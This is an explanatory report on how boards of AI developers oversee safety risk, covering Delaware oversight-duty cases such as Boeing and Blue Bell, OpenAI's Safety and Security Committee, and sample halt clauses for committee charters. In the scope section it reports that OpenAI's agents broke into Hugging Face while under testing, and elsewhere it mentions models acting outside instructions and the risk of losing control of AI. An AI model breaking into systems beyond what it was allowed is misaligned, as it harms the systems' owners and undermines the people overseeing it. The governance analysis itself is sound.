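# Board oversight of safety risk at AI developers: committee charters, communication with executives, and tabletop exercises

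## What a company board does and what the law expects it to oversee

The board of a company that builds AI systems oversees safety by checking how executives handle the dangers those systems pose, and by stepping in if they handle them poorly. The dangers include models that help people break into computer networks or make weapons, models that act outside their instructions, and theft of the models themselves. Company law has no special mechanisms for this, so directors rely on ones developed for other purposes: committees and their charters, audits, and a duty of oversight that Delaware's courts developed in cases about health care companies, an ice cream maker and an aircraft manufacturer.

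### Directors, executives and committees

A company's board of directors appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and is legally responsible for overseeing the company. The executives are the chief executive and the senior managers who run the company day to day. The chief executive often sits on the board too. An independent director is not an employee and has no material tie to the company, such as a consulting contract or a close relative among the executives. Stock exchanges and companies define "material" differently, so it helps to check the definition before relying on the label.

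A board can dismiss even a successful chief executive. In April 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery upheld a decision by the board of Market Basket, a supermarket chain, to suspend and then dismiss its long-serving and very successful chief executive. The court specialises in company disputes, and most large American companies have their legal home in Delaware. The chief executive had resisted the directors' oversight and their access to information, and had granted about $15 million in bonuses without their knowledge. According to Mondaq's *Board Authority Prevails Over Performance In CEO Removal*, the court held that a breakdown in governance can justify dismissal on its own, and that directors need not wait for harm before they act. In practice, a board may be unable to make a dismissal last. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days.

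Directors have final authority over a company but seldom have first-hand knowledge of its work. Most hold other posts and meet only a few times a year. Between meetings they rely on executives for information, and at meetings they mostly discuss papers written by the executives' staff. This arrangement works less well at an AI developer than at most companies, because a model may turn out to have an unplanned ability between meetings, and many directors could not interpret the test results without help.

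Boards manage their work partly by dividing it among committees, small groups of directors who each follow one subject closely and report to the rest of the board. Listed companies normally have one committee for audit and one for pay. A safety committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, follows safety and security risk. A committee's charter sets out its purpose, powers, membership and procedures in writing. The charter may give the committee a decision right, which is a stated power to approve, delay, halt or reverse something, or may limit it to giving advice.

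Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, a kind of for-profit company. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. Unlike directors of an ordinary company, they can give up profit for public safety without having to explain how shareholders gain in the long run. But the statute does little to make them do so. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Members of the public cannot sue over the balance, and shareholders can sue only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Anthropic also has a Long-Term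 Benefit Trust, which has power over the election of most of the company's directors.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them, such as tightening security, narrowing the release or perhaps stopping training. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework is the closest thing a board has to a standard for judging the company, because a director who cannot judge a test result can still ask whether the company responded to it as promised. But if executives write the framework and can revise it, a board that checks only for compliance holds them to a standard they set themselves. Someone therefore has to judge the framework too, and *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes a method for doing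 so.

### Three lines, and the one that reports to the board

Companies in many industries organize their risk checks using the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who take the risks, which at an AI developer are the teams that train and release models. The second line advises and checks the first, and would include the staff who test for dangerous capabilities or handle security and compliance. Both lines answer to the executives. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in the work it examines and gives the board its own assessment of whether the company's controls are adequate.

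Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he argued for internal audit in particular because dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, companies have trouble preventing a released model from causing harm, and developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. An internal auditor would not fix these problems directly, but would give directors an assessment of the controls by someone who did not build them.

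Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. Of these weaknesses, a board can do the most about capture. If the chief executive sets the head auditor's pay and edits the audit plan, the board receives another management report rather than an independent assessment.

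*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) divides the task into four choices: how much the audit should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information auditors may see, whether to employ auditors or hire them from outside, and how often to audit. Outside auditors are more independent, but each one who sees how a model works is another person who could leak it. Yearly audits are normal elsewhere, but at an AI developer they might miss several releases. The paper bases its argument on practice in other high-stakes industries, not on results at AI developers. It leaves to later research how internal audit, outside evaluators, safety teams and the board should divide the work.

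### The duty of oversight

Delaware company law requires none of these arrangements, but it does require directors to make a good-faith effort to learn about the company's central risks and to respond to the information they receive.

The duty goes back to a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery about Caremark International, a health-care company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Shareholders argued that the directors ought to have known. The court approved a modest settlement, and in doing so wrote that directors must try in good faith to have a system that brings such problems to their attention. Lawyers take from the case two ways to breach the duty:

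1. The directors utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls.
2. They set one up, then consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a "red flag", the courts' term for a clear warning of serious wrongdoing.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed both and classed them as breaches of the duty of loyalty. Companies may, and usually do, excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but they may not excuse disloyalty, so directors can still be personally liable for failures of oversight. To win, however, a plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, knowing that they were not doing their job. The Caremark court had already called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures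 Can Support* repeats that line in its account of a 2026 case.

Shareholders of Blue Bell Creameries, one of the largest American ice cream makers, showed that a Caremark claim can survive a motion to dismiss. According to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019), a 2015 listeria outbreak in Blue Bell's products killed three people, forced a total recall and nearly bankrupted the company. A lower court dismissed the claim, reasoning that Blue Bell had a food-safety system and that the complaint attacked only how well it worked. Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, reversed that decision for a unanimous Supreme Court. The court looked for a board-level food-safety system. According to JD Supra's summary, it found no committee responsible for food safety, no regular process for management to report on it and no schedule for directors to discuss it.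 Nominal compliance with the food regulator's rules was not enough, because those rules governed the company and did not keep the board informed.

### Boeing, twice

The fullest judicial account of a board unaware of a safety problem concerns Boeing. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed the plane's nose down. Zurn (2021) let the shareholders' claim against the directors go ahead in *In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. She took the shareholders' allegations as true, as a court must at that stage, though they drew heavily on Boeing's own minutes and emails.

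Boeing's board had five standing committees, but none was responsible for aircraft safety and none of their charters mentioned it. The company had a yearly risk review and an internal audit group, so the board formally had its third line of defense, but both focused on production and finance. Employees' safety complaints went to an internal review body with no link to the board. When the board approved the 737 MAX in 2011, no director asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people who were there.

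After the first crash, the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, waited a week to write to the directors. In a half-page email, he told them that the fleet was safe and did not mention the software. He sent further updates when he chose to, mostly about publicity and deliveries. The directors asked for little. In February 2019 they formally resolved to delay any investigation of their own, and the second crash followed in March. They did not hear until April from the heads of engineering and of safety at the division that built the plane.

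Plaintiffs find bad faith hard to show, but in this case the directors' own words provided evidence of it. After the second crash, director Arthur Collins wrote that at the medical-device maker Medtronic, where he and a fellow Boeing director had served, every board meeting opened with product quality and safety, before finances. Zurn took the correspondence as a sign that directors knew what they should have had in place. She drew the same inference from another director's untrue statement to the press. David Calhoun had said that the board met very quickly after the first crash.

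The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and the court approved the terms in March 2022. The money went to Boeing because the claim belonged to the company. Boeing also agreed to create an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate the posts of chief executive and board chair.

Those reforms faced a test of sorts in January 2024, when a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again before the same judge, but this time Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the claim on 13 August 2026. The facts that decided the two rulings compare as follows.

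| | Board before the second crash (Zurn, 2021) | Board from 2022 to 2024 (Zurn, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for aircraft safety | None | Aerospace Safety Committee, which met at least 23 times in two and a half years |
| Place on the agenda | Not a regular item | Discussed at every board meeting |
| News of a serious incident | At the chief executive's discretion; first email after a week | Due within 24 hours, or as soon as practicable; the committee met within a day |
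| Employees' concerns | No route to the board | Regular reports on the scheme for raising them |
| Result | Claim went ahead; settled for $237.5 million | Claim dismissed |

The shareholders had filled 95 pages with warnings taken from reports to the board. The judge thought this risked turning good reporting into evidence of disloyalty, and that most of the warnings described ordinary manufacturing trouble or had nothing to do with the missing bolts. One warning shows how much latitude directors have. Workers at Boeing had been certifying production steps incorrectly, and according to a 2023 report to the board, the problem had held steady since 2021 and efforts to fix it had not yet produced meaningful improvement. The court considered this a risk that management was still working on and saw no need for the board to act.

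The two rulings are of limited use for judging a safety committee, because courts ask whether directors had an oversight system and attended to it in good faith, not whether it kept the product safe. A board can fully meet its duty and still fail to prevent an accident. The duty is a low minimum standard, and *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues at the law firm Fried Frank, suggests that it may have become lower.

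Some boards still face claims that they breached this duty. In January 2026 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss claims that directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to reports of sexual assault. According to Mondaq's description of the complaint, the chief executive had concealed credible reports. Blue Bell's directors went to trial, and testimony ended in late March 2026, more than a decade after the outbreak. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, even though their evidence about how warnings reached them had surprised the court.

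### Where the duty stops

Shareholders enforce the duty after the damage is done, by suing on the company's behalf in what lawyers call a derivative action. Any money recovered goes to the company. Since a board normally decides whether its company sues, the shareholders must first show, with specific facts, that a majority of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability and so cannot be trusted with the decision. They usually get those facts by demanding the company's books and records, which is one reason board minutes matter so much in these cases. People the company has hurt have no part in the action. The families of the crash victims received compensation by other routes, including Boeing's agreements with federal prosecutors. Zurn acknowledged that this might sound callous when she wrote that company law recognises "another set of victims", the firm and its stockholders.

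Shareholders would therefore have no loss to recover if a disaster fell wholly on outsiders and cost the developer nothing, though a large disaster would probably cost it a good deal. A harder question is whether directors can be liable for ignoring a risk of harm that breaks no law, and the 2026 Boeing ruling contains support for both answers. Its main text defines a red flag as a sign that the company was breaking the law or "otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which could include lawful but dangerous conduct. But a footnote quotes an earlier case to the effect that the risks ignored must be obvious and material violations of law. The ruling also distinguishes legal risk, where directors have no discretion to disobey, from business risk, where courts defer to them. It cites a 2022 decision about the hack of the software company SolarWinds, in which the court observed that no Delaware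 case had yet imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although it could imagine an extreme case that would.

*Marchand* and the first Boeing ruling are the best support for the broader reading, because in both the courts treated safety as "mission critical" and were concerned about suffering among customers and the public. But makers of ice cream and aircraft are subject to detailed safety regulations, so neither case shows what a court would do without such rules. Much of what an AI safety committee considers, such as whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen, may not involve a breach of any statute. Even so, a claim would seem to have a fair chance against a board that had no safety reporting at all, though it would probably fail if the board had received the test results and misjudged them.

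Legislation can turn a business risk into a legal one. Delaware courts do not excuse directors who knowingly have their company break the law for profit, a rule the courts associate with a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy. The rule covers only binding law that applies to the company. In October 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed such a claim against directors of the biotechnology company Illumina, who had closed a merger in defiance of a European order that later proved to have no legal basis (A&O Shearman, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Massey Claims Arising From Close Of Merger*, 2026). A promise in a voluntary frontier safety framework is not binding law either. But California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Where a requirement like that binds a company, directors who knowingly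 let it ignore its own framework would be in a much weaker legal position.

No court seems to have tested any of this on an AI developer. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. The closest a large developer's directors have come to a judgment is an $8 billion claim against Meta's directors over users' privacy, which went to trial in July 2025 and settled on the second day. It was perhaps the first oversight claim against a public company's director to reach trial, according to an article by Yehonatan Shiman on Columbia Law School's company-law blog.

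Shareholders have begun to file claims about AI itself, and so far these concern the data that companies train on. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' liability insurance, reported one against Adobe's directors and officers in April 2026, after copyright owners had sued the company. It also reported that a similar claim against Microsoft's directors and officers followed on 30 June. In November, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* (Eslinger, 2026) described a suit in a California federal court over creative works, images and voiceprints. Plaintiffs in such cases can cite copyright and biometric privacy statutes, but a shareholder who objected to the release of a dangerous model would often have no statute to cite.

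## Writing the charter of a board safety committee

Delaware law lets directors oversee safety without a special committee, as long as they make a good-faith effort to stay informed. Two recent documents set more definite expectations for developers of advanced AI, but signing them is voluntary.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models, which could cause harm on a scale that the Act calls systemic risk. A company that signs the chapter agrees to allocate responsibility for this risk at every level, from the teams that build models up to the board. It must assign responsibility for overseeing how the company handles the risk, managing the risk, supporting and monitoring that work, and giving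 assurance that the work is adequate. The company can assign the oversight to a specific committee of its board or to another suitable independent body. It also agrees to supply the people, money, information and computing power that these jobs need. The code lets the company decide what powers the committee has.

The second document is a one-page accord that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a board committee. According to Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, which quotes the text, each company is to designate an "independent committee of the board of directors to oversee and receive reports" from the people who run the controls and from the auditors.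 The committee is also to "ensure any issues identified are remediated".

The accord is voluntary. Trump described it as "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), and the signatories accepted only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. In late October, the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that Trump had followed up by creating an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, and that Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which covers much of the same ground, including corporate governance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or single testing method. It is unclear whether any signatory has created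 or changed a board committee because of the accord.

A committee cannot ensure that a problem gets fixed unless it has some power over the people who would fix it. Neither document grants that power, so the committee's charter has to grant it.

### OpenAI's committee from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has changed form several times, so it is useful for comparing clauses. OpenAI has not published the board resolution that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders know the terms mainly from company announcements and agreements with two state attorneys general.

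OpenAI's board formed its safety committee on 28 May 2024 to make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. The four directors on the committee were Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Five senior staff also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

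In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent oversight committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Sam Altman left the committee, seemingly to address concerns about conflicts of interest (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*).

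A year later OpenAI reorganized. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which runs the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, each agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the commitments to California, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out those to Delaware, which closely match. Under both sets of commitments, the SSC stays in the foundation and keeps its power to halt a release.

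Most recently, Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works to align advanced AI with human interests.

### Scope

A charter can limit the committee to reviewing releases, or it can also cover training, internal use and the security of the models. A committee that reviews only releases is easier to run, because a release has a date and the company already prepares test results for it.

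A model can do harm before anyone releases it, and thieves can steal it as soon as it exists. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was still testing the models behind them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that criticized OpenAI's restructuring, traces the problem to training two months earlier. A committee with authority only over releases would have had no formal say in decisions about that training or testing.

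The argument against a wide scope is that part-time directors cannot follow every experiment. A workable compromise is to cover every stage but set a threshold at each. For example, the committee might oversee only training runs above a certain size, and internal use only of models with a capability rated dangerous under the company's framework.

The SSC's formal scope has been broad from the start. In May 2024 it covered OpenAI's "projects and operations", though the committee could only make recommendations. Under the memorandum, the committee oversees safety and security practices in model development and deployment, but the sentence on halting refers only to releases. The committee could argue that pausing a training run is a lesser measure and so falls within its power. Executives could reply that the parties would have mentioned training if they had meant to include it.

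An earlier comparison by Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's nonprofit had kept control over safety and security decisions and the power to choose the company's directors, but had otherwise lost control of the business. The extent of the nonprofit's control therefore depends partly on what counts as a safety and security decision, which OpenAI has not explained. The coalition asks, for instance, whether the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had any input into the company's contract with the Pentagon.

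If a charter borrows its definitions from the company's safety framework, executives can also narrow the committee's remit by revising the framework. OpenAI now has two such frameworks. Its Preparedness Framework applies to models that staff use internally. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026 to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code, applies largely to models that outsiders use, according to Not For Private Gain. Writing the definitions into the charter itself is safer.

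### Decision rights

The weakest right a charter can give the committee is the right to advise. Executives still make the decision and answer for it, so responsibility stays clear, and this suits a new committee that is still learning the subject. But an executive who disagrees can ignore the advice. A right to delay makes executives wait, usually until they have dealt with a concern. A right to halt stops them with no set time limit. A right to reverse applies to decisions that executives have already carried out, so the committee can have a model withdrawn if a danger emerges after release. Reversal comes too late for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the committee needs the power to act before release.

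The SSC has moved up this scale. In May 2024, it could only make recommendations. By September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it and the full board had authority to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". The announcement did not specify who would decide whether those concerns had been addressed. Under the 2025 memorandum, the SSC can require measures to reduce a risk and can go as far as stopping a release, even if the model is within the risk thresholds that would normally allow the company to release it.

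The last part matters most, because it means the committee isn't bound by a standard that executives wrote. The SSC can stop a model that passes every test in the framework, for example because the tests missed something. In the 2024 announcement, OpenAI also said that the committee would approve a new framework with criteria for launching models.

Under the memorandum, the foundation and the company were also to sign a contract giving the SSC a power that may be even stronger, an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. The committee needs a contract because it belongs to the foundation, while the people who release models work for the company. Without one, the foundation's main recourse would be to replace the company's directors, a drastic way to settle a dispute about one model.

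If a committee does nothing, a release that needs its approval waits, but a release that it can only halt goes ahead. The word "effective" leaves it unclear whether the contract creates an approval right or only a power to halt. OpenAI had to send the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

### Members, quorum and recusal

Excluding the chief executive is easy to justify, because the committee judges the chief executive's decisions. Staff are a harder case because they know the most. In May 2024 the SSC's members included Altman and five staff who worked for him. Delaware law lets a board delegate its powers only to committees made up of directors, so a committee with staff as members can do little more than advise. Staff can attend meetings and answer questions without being members.

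At least some members should be able to read a test report without help, as Kolter and Christiano clearly can. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put his subjective probability of a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders should judge the committee by the same standard, because an expert member who worries about the risk is a good sign but has only one vote among several.

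A charter should define independence and name who applies the definition. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Its only independence rule for the SSC is that the chair must not be a director of the company. Altman sits on the foundation's board, and the memorandum would not stop that board from putting him back on the committee as an ordinary member. The unpublished resolution may forbid this, but a charter should do so explicitly.

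Quorum, the number of members who must be present for a decision to count, can determine the outcome. In a Delaware company the default is a majority of the committee, and a majority of those present can then decide. On a committee of five, three members can hold a meeting and two can carry a vote. If the members from 2024 all still serve, three of the SSC's five members, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, are also directors of the company, and they could meet and clear a model without Kolter or Christiano. A charter can prevent this by requiring that at least one member with no seat on the company's board be present. Such members could then block a meeting by staying away, so the rule should lapse if none of them attends a second meeting called at short notice.

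Committees can also act without meeting, but Delaware law then requires every member's consent. In an emergency, one unreachable director would be enough to prevent this. The charter should therefore allow meetings by telephone at a few hours' notice.

Recusal means that a director with a conflict leaves the discussion and does not vote. The charter has to specify who decides whether a conflict exists, because directors are poor judges of their own conflicts. It also has to specify who fills a recused director's seat, because two recusals can leave a small committee without a quorum. Delaware law lets a board name alternates in advance.

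Christiano's appointment shows that a committee member who holds a second position may need to recuse himself from some matters in both roles. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's work, but the announcement does not cover SSC discussions about OpenAI's dealings with the center or about a rival's model that he learned about there.

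### Information, advisers and money

A committee can rely on briefings from executives, or its charter can give it the right to question any employee and see any document. Executives have reasonable grounds to prefer briefings, since raw documents can mislead people who do not work with them, and wider access makes leaks more likely. But a committee that sees only what executives select cannot check whether they left out anything important. Boeing's directors had this problem with the 737 MAX, which they learned about mainly from the chief executive.

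In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised the SSC briefings by company leaders, regular technical reports and "regular engagement" with the safety and security teams. The memorandum also lets the chair, Kolter, attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He receives everything the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. Christiano is a non-voting observer on the same board. These rights prevent an information gap between the two boards, but they don't give the chair access to anything executives have withheld from the company's directors. A strong charter would add a right to question staff in private and to obtain test results, incident logs and internal dissent directly.

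Directors who cannot assess evidence themselves need advisers they have chosen. In May 2024, OpenAI, rather than its safety committee, said it would retain outside experts for the committee's work, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin. An adviser hired by the company has some reason not to upset its executives. A charter can let the committee hire and dismiss its own lawyers and technical experts, and require the company to pay them.

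The 2025 memorandum requires the company to provide the foundation, free of charge, with the staff, models, research and tools that it reasonably needs for its mission. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides, and the company cannot end the arrangement without the foundation's written consent. The weakness is that this right belongs to the foundation rather than the SSC. If the SSC wanted ten engineers and the executives offered two, the whole foundation board would decide, and most of its members are directors of the company. California's attorney general secured the right for his office to hire experts to review major transactions at the foundation's expense, but the memorandum gives the SSC no similar right.

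Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. This isn't conclusive, because the support agreement is also unpublished. But the SSC's members are part-time, and a right to request staff does little unless someone uses it. A fixed budget and at least one employee who reports to the chair would be easier for outsiders to verify than the use of that right.

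### Meetings, reports and amendments

A fixed meeting schedule ensures that the committee discusses safety even when executives have nothing they want to raise. Quarterly meetings are a common minimum for board committees, but an AI developer can release several models between meetings. Boeing's safety committee met about nine times a year after the crashes. An AI developer's charter could require a meeting every quarter, another before each major release, and one whenever the chair or any two members ask. The SSC's published terms don't set a minimum number of meetings.

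The committee should report its decisions, its reasons and any dissent to the full board after every meeting. Otherwise the other directors may assume that someone else is taking care of safety. OpenAI now has two boards to inform. In 2024, when one board governed everything, OpenAI promised the full board periodic briefings on safety and security. Since the reorganization, the SSC has answered to the foundation's board, and Kolter has no vote on the company's board. A charter for this kind of structure should state which board receives the report and how soon the other one sees it.

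A full board can normally amend a committee's charter by simple majority, so it can remove any of the committee's powers. OpenAI's SSC draws its authority from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024, so in principle the same body can rewrite it. But the memorandum requires OpenAI to notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, and to promptly supply any material amendment to the contract on approvals. OpenAI and the attorney general can terminate the memorandum only jointly, and disputes go to a San Francisco court.

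This is better protection than most board committees have. But while the memorandum guarantees 21 days' notice of a change of control or a change to the company's mission, it sets no notice period for a change to the SSC's authority and requires no notice when the board replaces a member. A board that wanted a more compliant committee could replace its members without changing its powers. To make that harder, a charter can require a two-thirds vote and public notice to amend the charter or remove a member.

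### How the power to halt fits with the Preparedness Framework

Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) explains that the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The framework's April 2025 edition lets the SSC review decisions afterward and ask for reports, and lets the board reverse a decision.

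The advisory group and the SSC review the same model, but the group works for Altman and he can overrule it, while the SSC does not work for him and can overrule his decision. This leaves the decision to Altman, who has the time and information to make it, and the directors step in only when they think he is wrong.

The framework does not reflect the memorandum, though. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it since before the reorganization. The framework did not mention that OpenAI now consists of two entities, or that the SSC can require safeguards and stop a release. None of its steps required sending a model to the committee. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework.

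The committee's charter and the company's framework should describe the same sequence of steps for approving a release. The simplest way to connect them is a waiting period. After the chief executive approves a release, the company sends the committee the advisory group's recommendation, including any disagreement, and waits perhaps five working days before launch. Without this wait, the committee might not learn of the decision until customers do.

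### Overlapping boards and a default of release

Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, regards the SSC as a "critical decision maker" and the 2025 terms as a real constraint on OpenAI. Under OpenAI's original proposal, the nonprofit would have stopped overseeing the business. After more than a year of review, Jennings and her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, kept the nonprofit in control and its safety committee outside the company. They also obtained a rule that the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests. This is stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. The rule also covers the SSC's decisions, so a director who sits on both boards has to apply the same test on each.

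OpenAI's own argument relies more on who the members are. When the foundation appointed Christiano, it described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and argued that its governance is stronger with members prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. There is also a practical argument for some overlap between the boards, since directors who attend the company's meetings know its plans. A safety committee made up entirely of outsiders could be well protected from influence but poorly informed.

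But the foundation's and company's boards overlap heavily. Until Christiano arrived, Kolter was the only foundation director without a seat on the company's board. Delaware required at least two such directors within a year, including Kolter, and Christiano is the second. California's version refers to one more "current" director, which on a strict reading means someone who was already on the board in October 2025, though the attorney general seems very unlikely to object to Christiano on that ground. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

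Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, thinks the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals did. But she also told Stokel-Walker that, for directors on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered a request for details on how it would preserve the foundation's independence. The memorandum does require yearly training, given by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer, to remind directors on both boards that their duty is to the mission.

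The mission-only rule partly addresses the overlap. It prevents a director from justifying a model's release by citing a duty to shareholders. But the director could still persuade themselves that a profitable release serves the mission, and the rule applies only to decisions that OpenAI classes as safety and security.

The other doubt is that a release may go ahead by default. If the SSC's power is in practice a veto, part-time directors can stop a release only if they learn of a problem, meet, agree and confront a chief executive who has announced a date. If any of these steps fails, the release goes ahead without anyone having decided that the model is safe. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, quoted in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's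 testimony in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays weakens that objection somewhat.

Developers update models constantly, so a committee that had to approve every change would either delay harmless ones or approve whatever it received. It would also start to share responsibility for decisions it is supposed to judge. It is probably better to require the committee's approval for the most dangerous class of models and give it a veto over everything else. OpenAI's framework already sorts models by capability, so the company would not have to invent the classes.

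### A halt clause in two versions

The following clauses are invented. The weak one reads:

> If the Committee reasonably concludes that a model exceeds a risk threshold in the safety framework, it may recommend that the company delay the model's public release until management has addressed the concern.

The strong one reads:

> The company may not release a covered model without the Committee's written approval. The Committee, or its chair alone for up to seven days, may order the company to stop training, using or offering any model for any safety or security reason, even if the model is below every threshold in the safety framework. The chief executive must carry out the order within 24 hours. It remains in force until the Committee lifts it.

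| Weak wording | Strong wording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "may recommend" | "may order" | The chief executive can decline a recommendation. Refusing an order breaks the company's own rules and gives the board grounds for dismissal. |
| "delay" | "stop" | A delay presumes that the release will happen. After a stop, executives have to make the case for starting again. |
| "public release" | "training, using or offering" | The committee can act while a model is still in the laboratory, and "offering" lets it withdraw one that customers already use. |
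| "reasonably concludes" | No equivalent | Executives can no longer argue about whether the committee was reasonable while the launch proceeds. |
| "exceeds a risk threshold" | "any safety or security reason, even if the model is below every threshold" | The committee can respond to a danger that the framework's authors did not foresee. |
| "until management has addressed the concern" | "until the Committee lifts it" | The committee, and not the executives, decides when the problem is over. |
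| No rule for silence | "may not release ... until the Committee has approved" | If the committee is uninformed, divided or unable to meet, a covered model stays unreleased. |
| No power between meetings | "its chair alone for up to seven days" | One director can stop a model overnight, but needs colleagues' support to keep it stopped. |
| No deadline | "within 24 hours" | Executives cannot comply so slowly that the order loses its point. |

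The word "covered" limits the approval rule to models that the charter defines as dangerous enough to need it. If executives decide which models count, they can avoid the rule by classifying a model one level lower. The charter should define "covered" by test results or the amount of computing used in training, and let the committee add models on its own initiative. It should also define "safety or security reason", or at least list examples that include cyberattacks, weapons, theft of the model and loss of control over it. Otherwise executives could avoid following an order by disputing that it was given for such a reason.

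## What published charters tell outsiders

Outsiders can check a safety committee's powers only if the company publishes them. American rules don't require that, so a company can announce a safety committee and name its members but keep the charter private. Regulators wrote most of the rules on committee charters after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, so the rules cover the committees that handle audit, executive pay and director nominations.

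### Which charters a company must publish

Stock exchanges decide which committees a listed company must have. The New York Stock Exchange requires three, for audit, pay and nominations. Each must consist of independent directors and have a written charter on the company's website. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and now Anthropic trade, requires written charters for audit and pay, but lets a company set out how it nominates directors in a board resolution instead of a charter.

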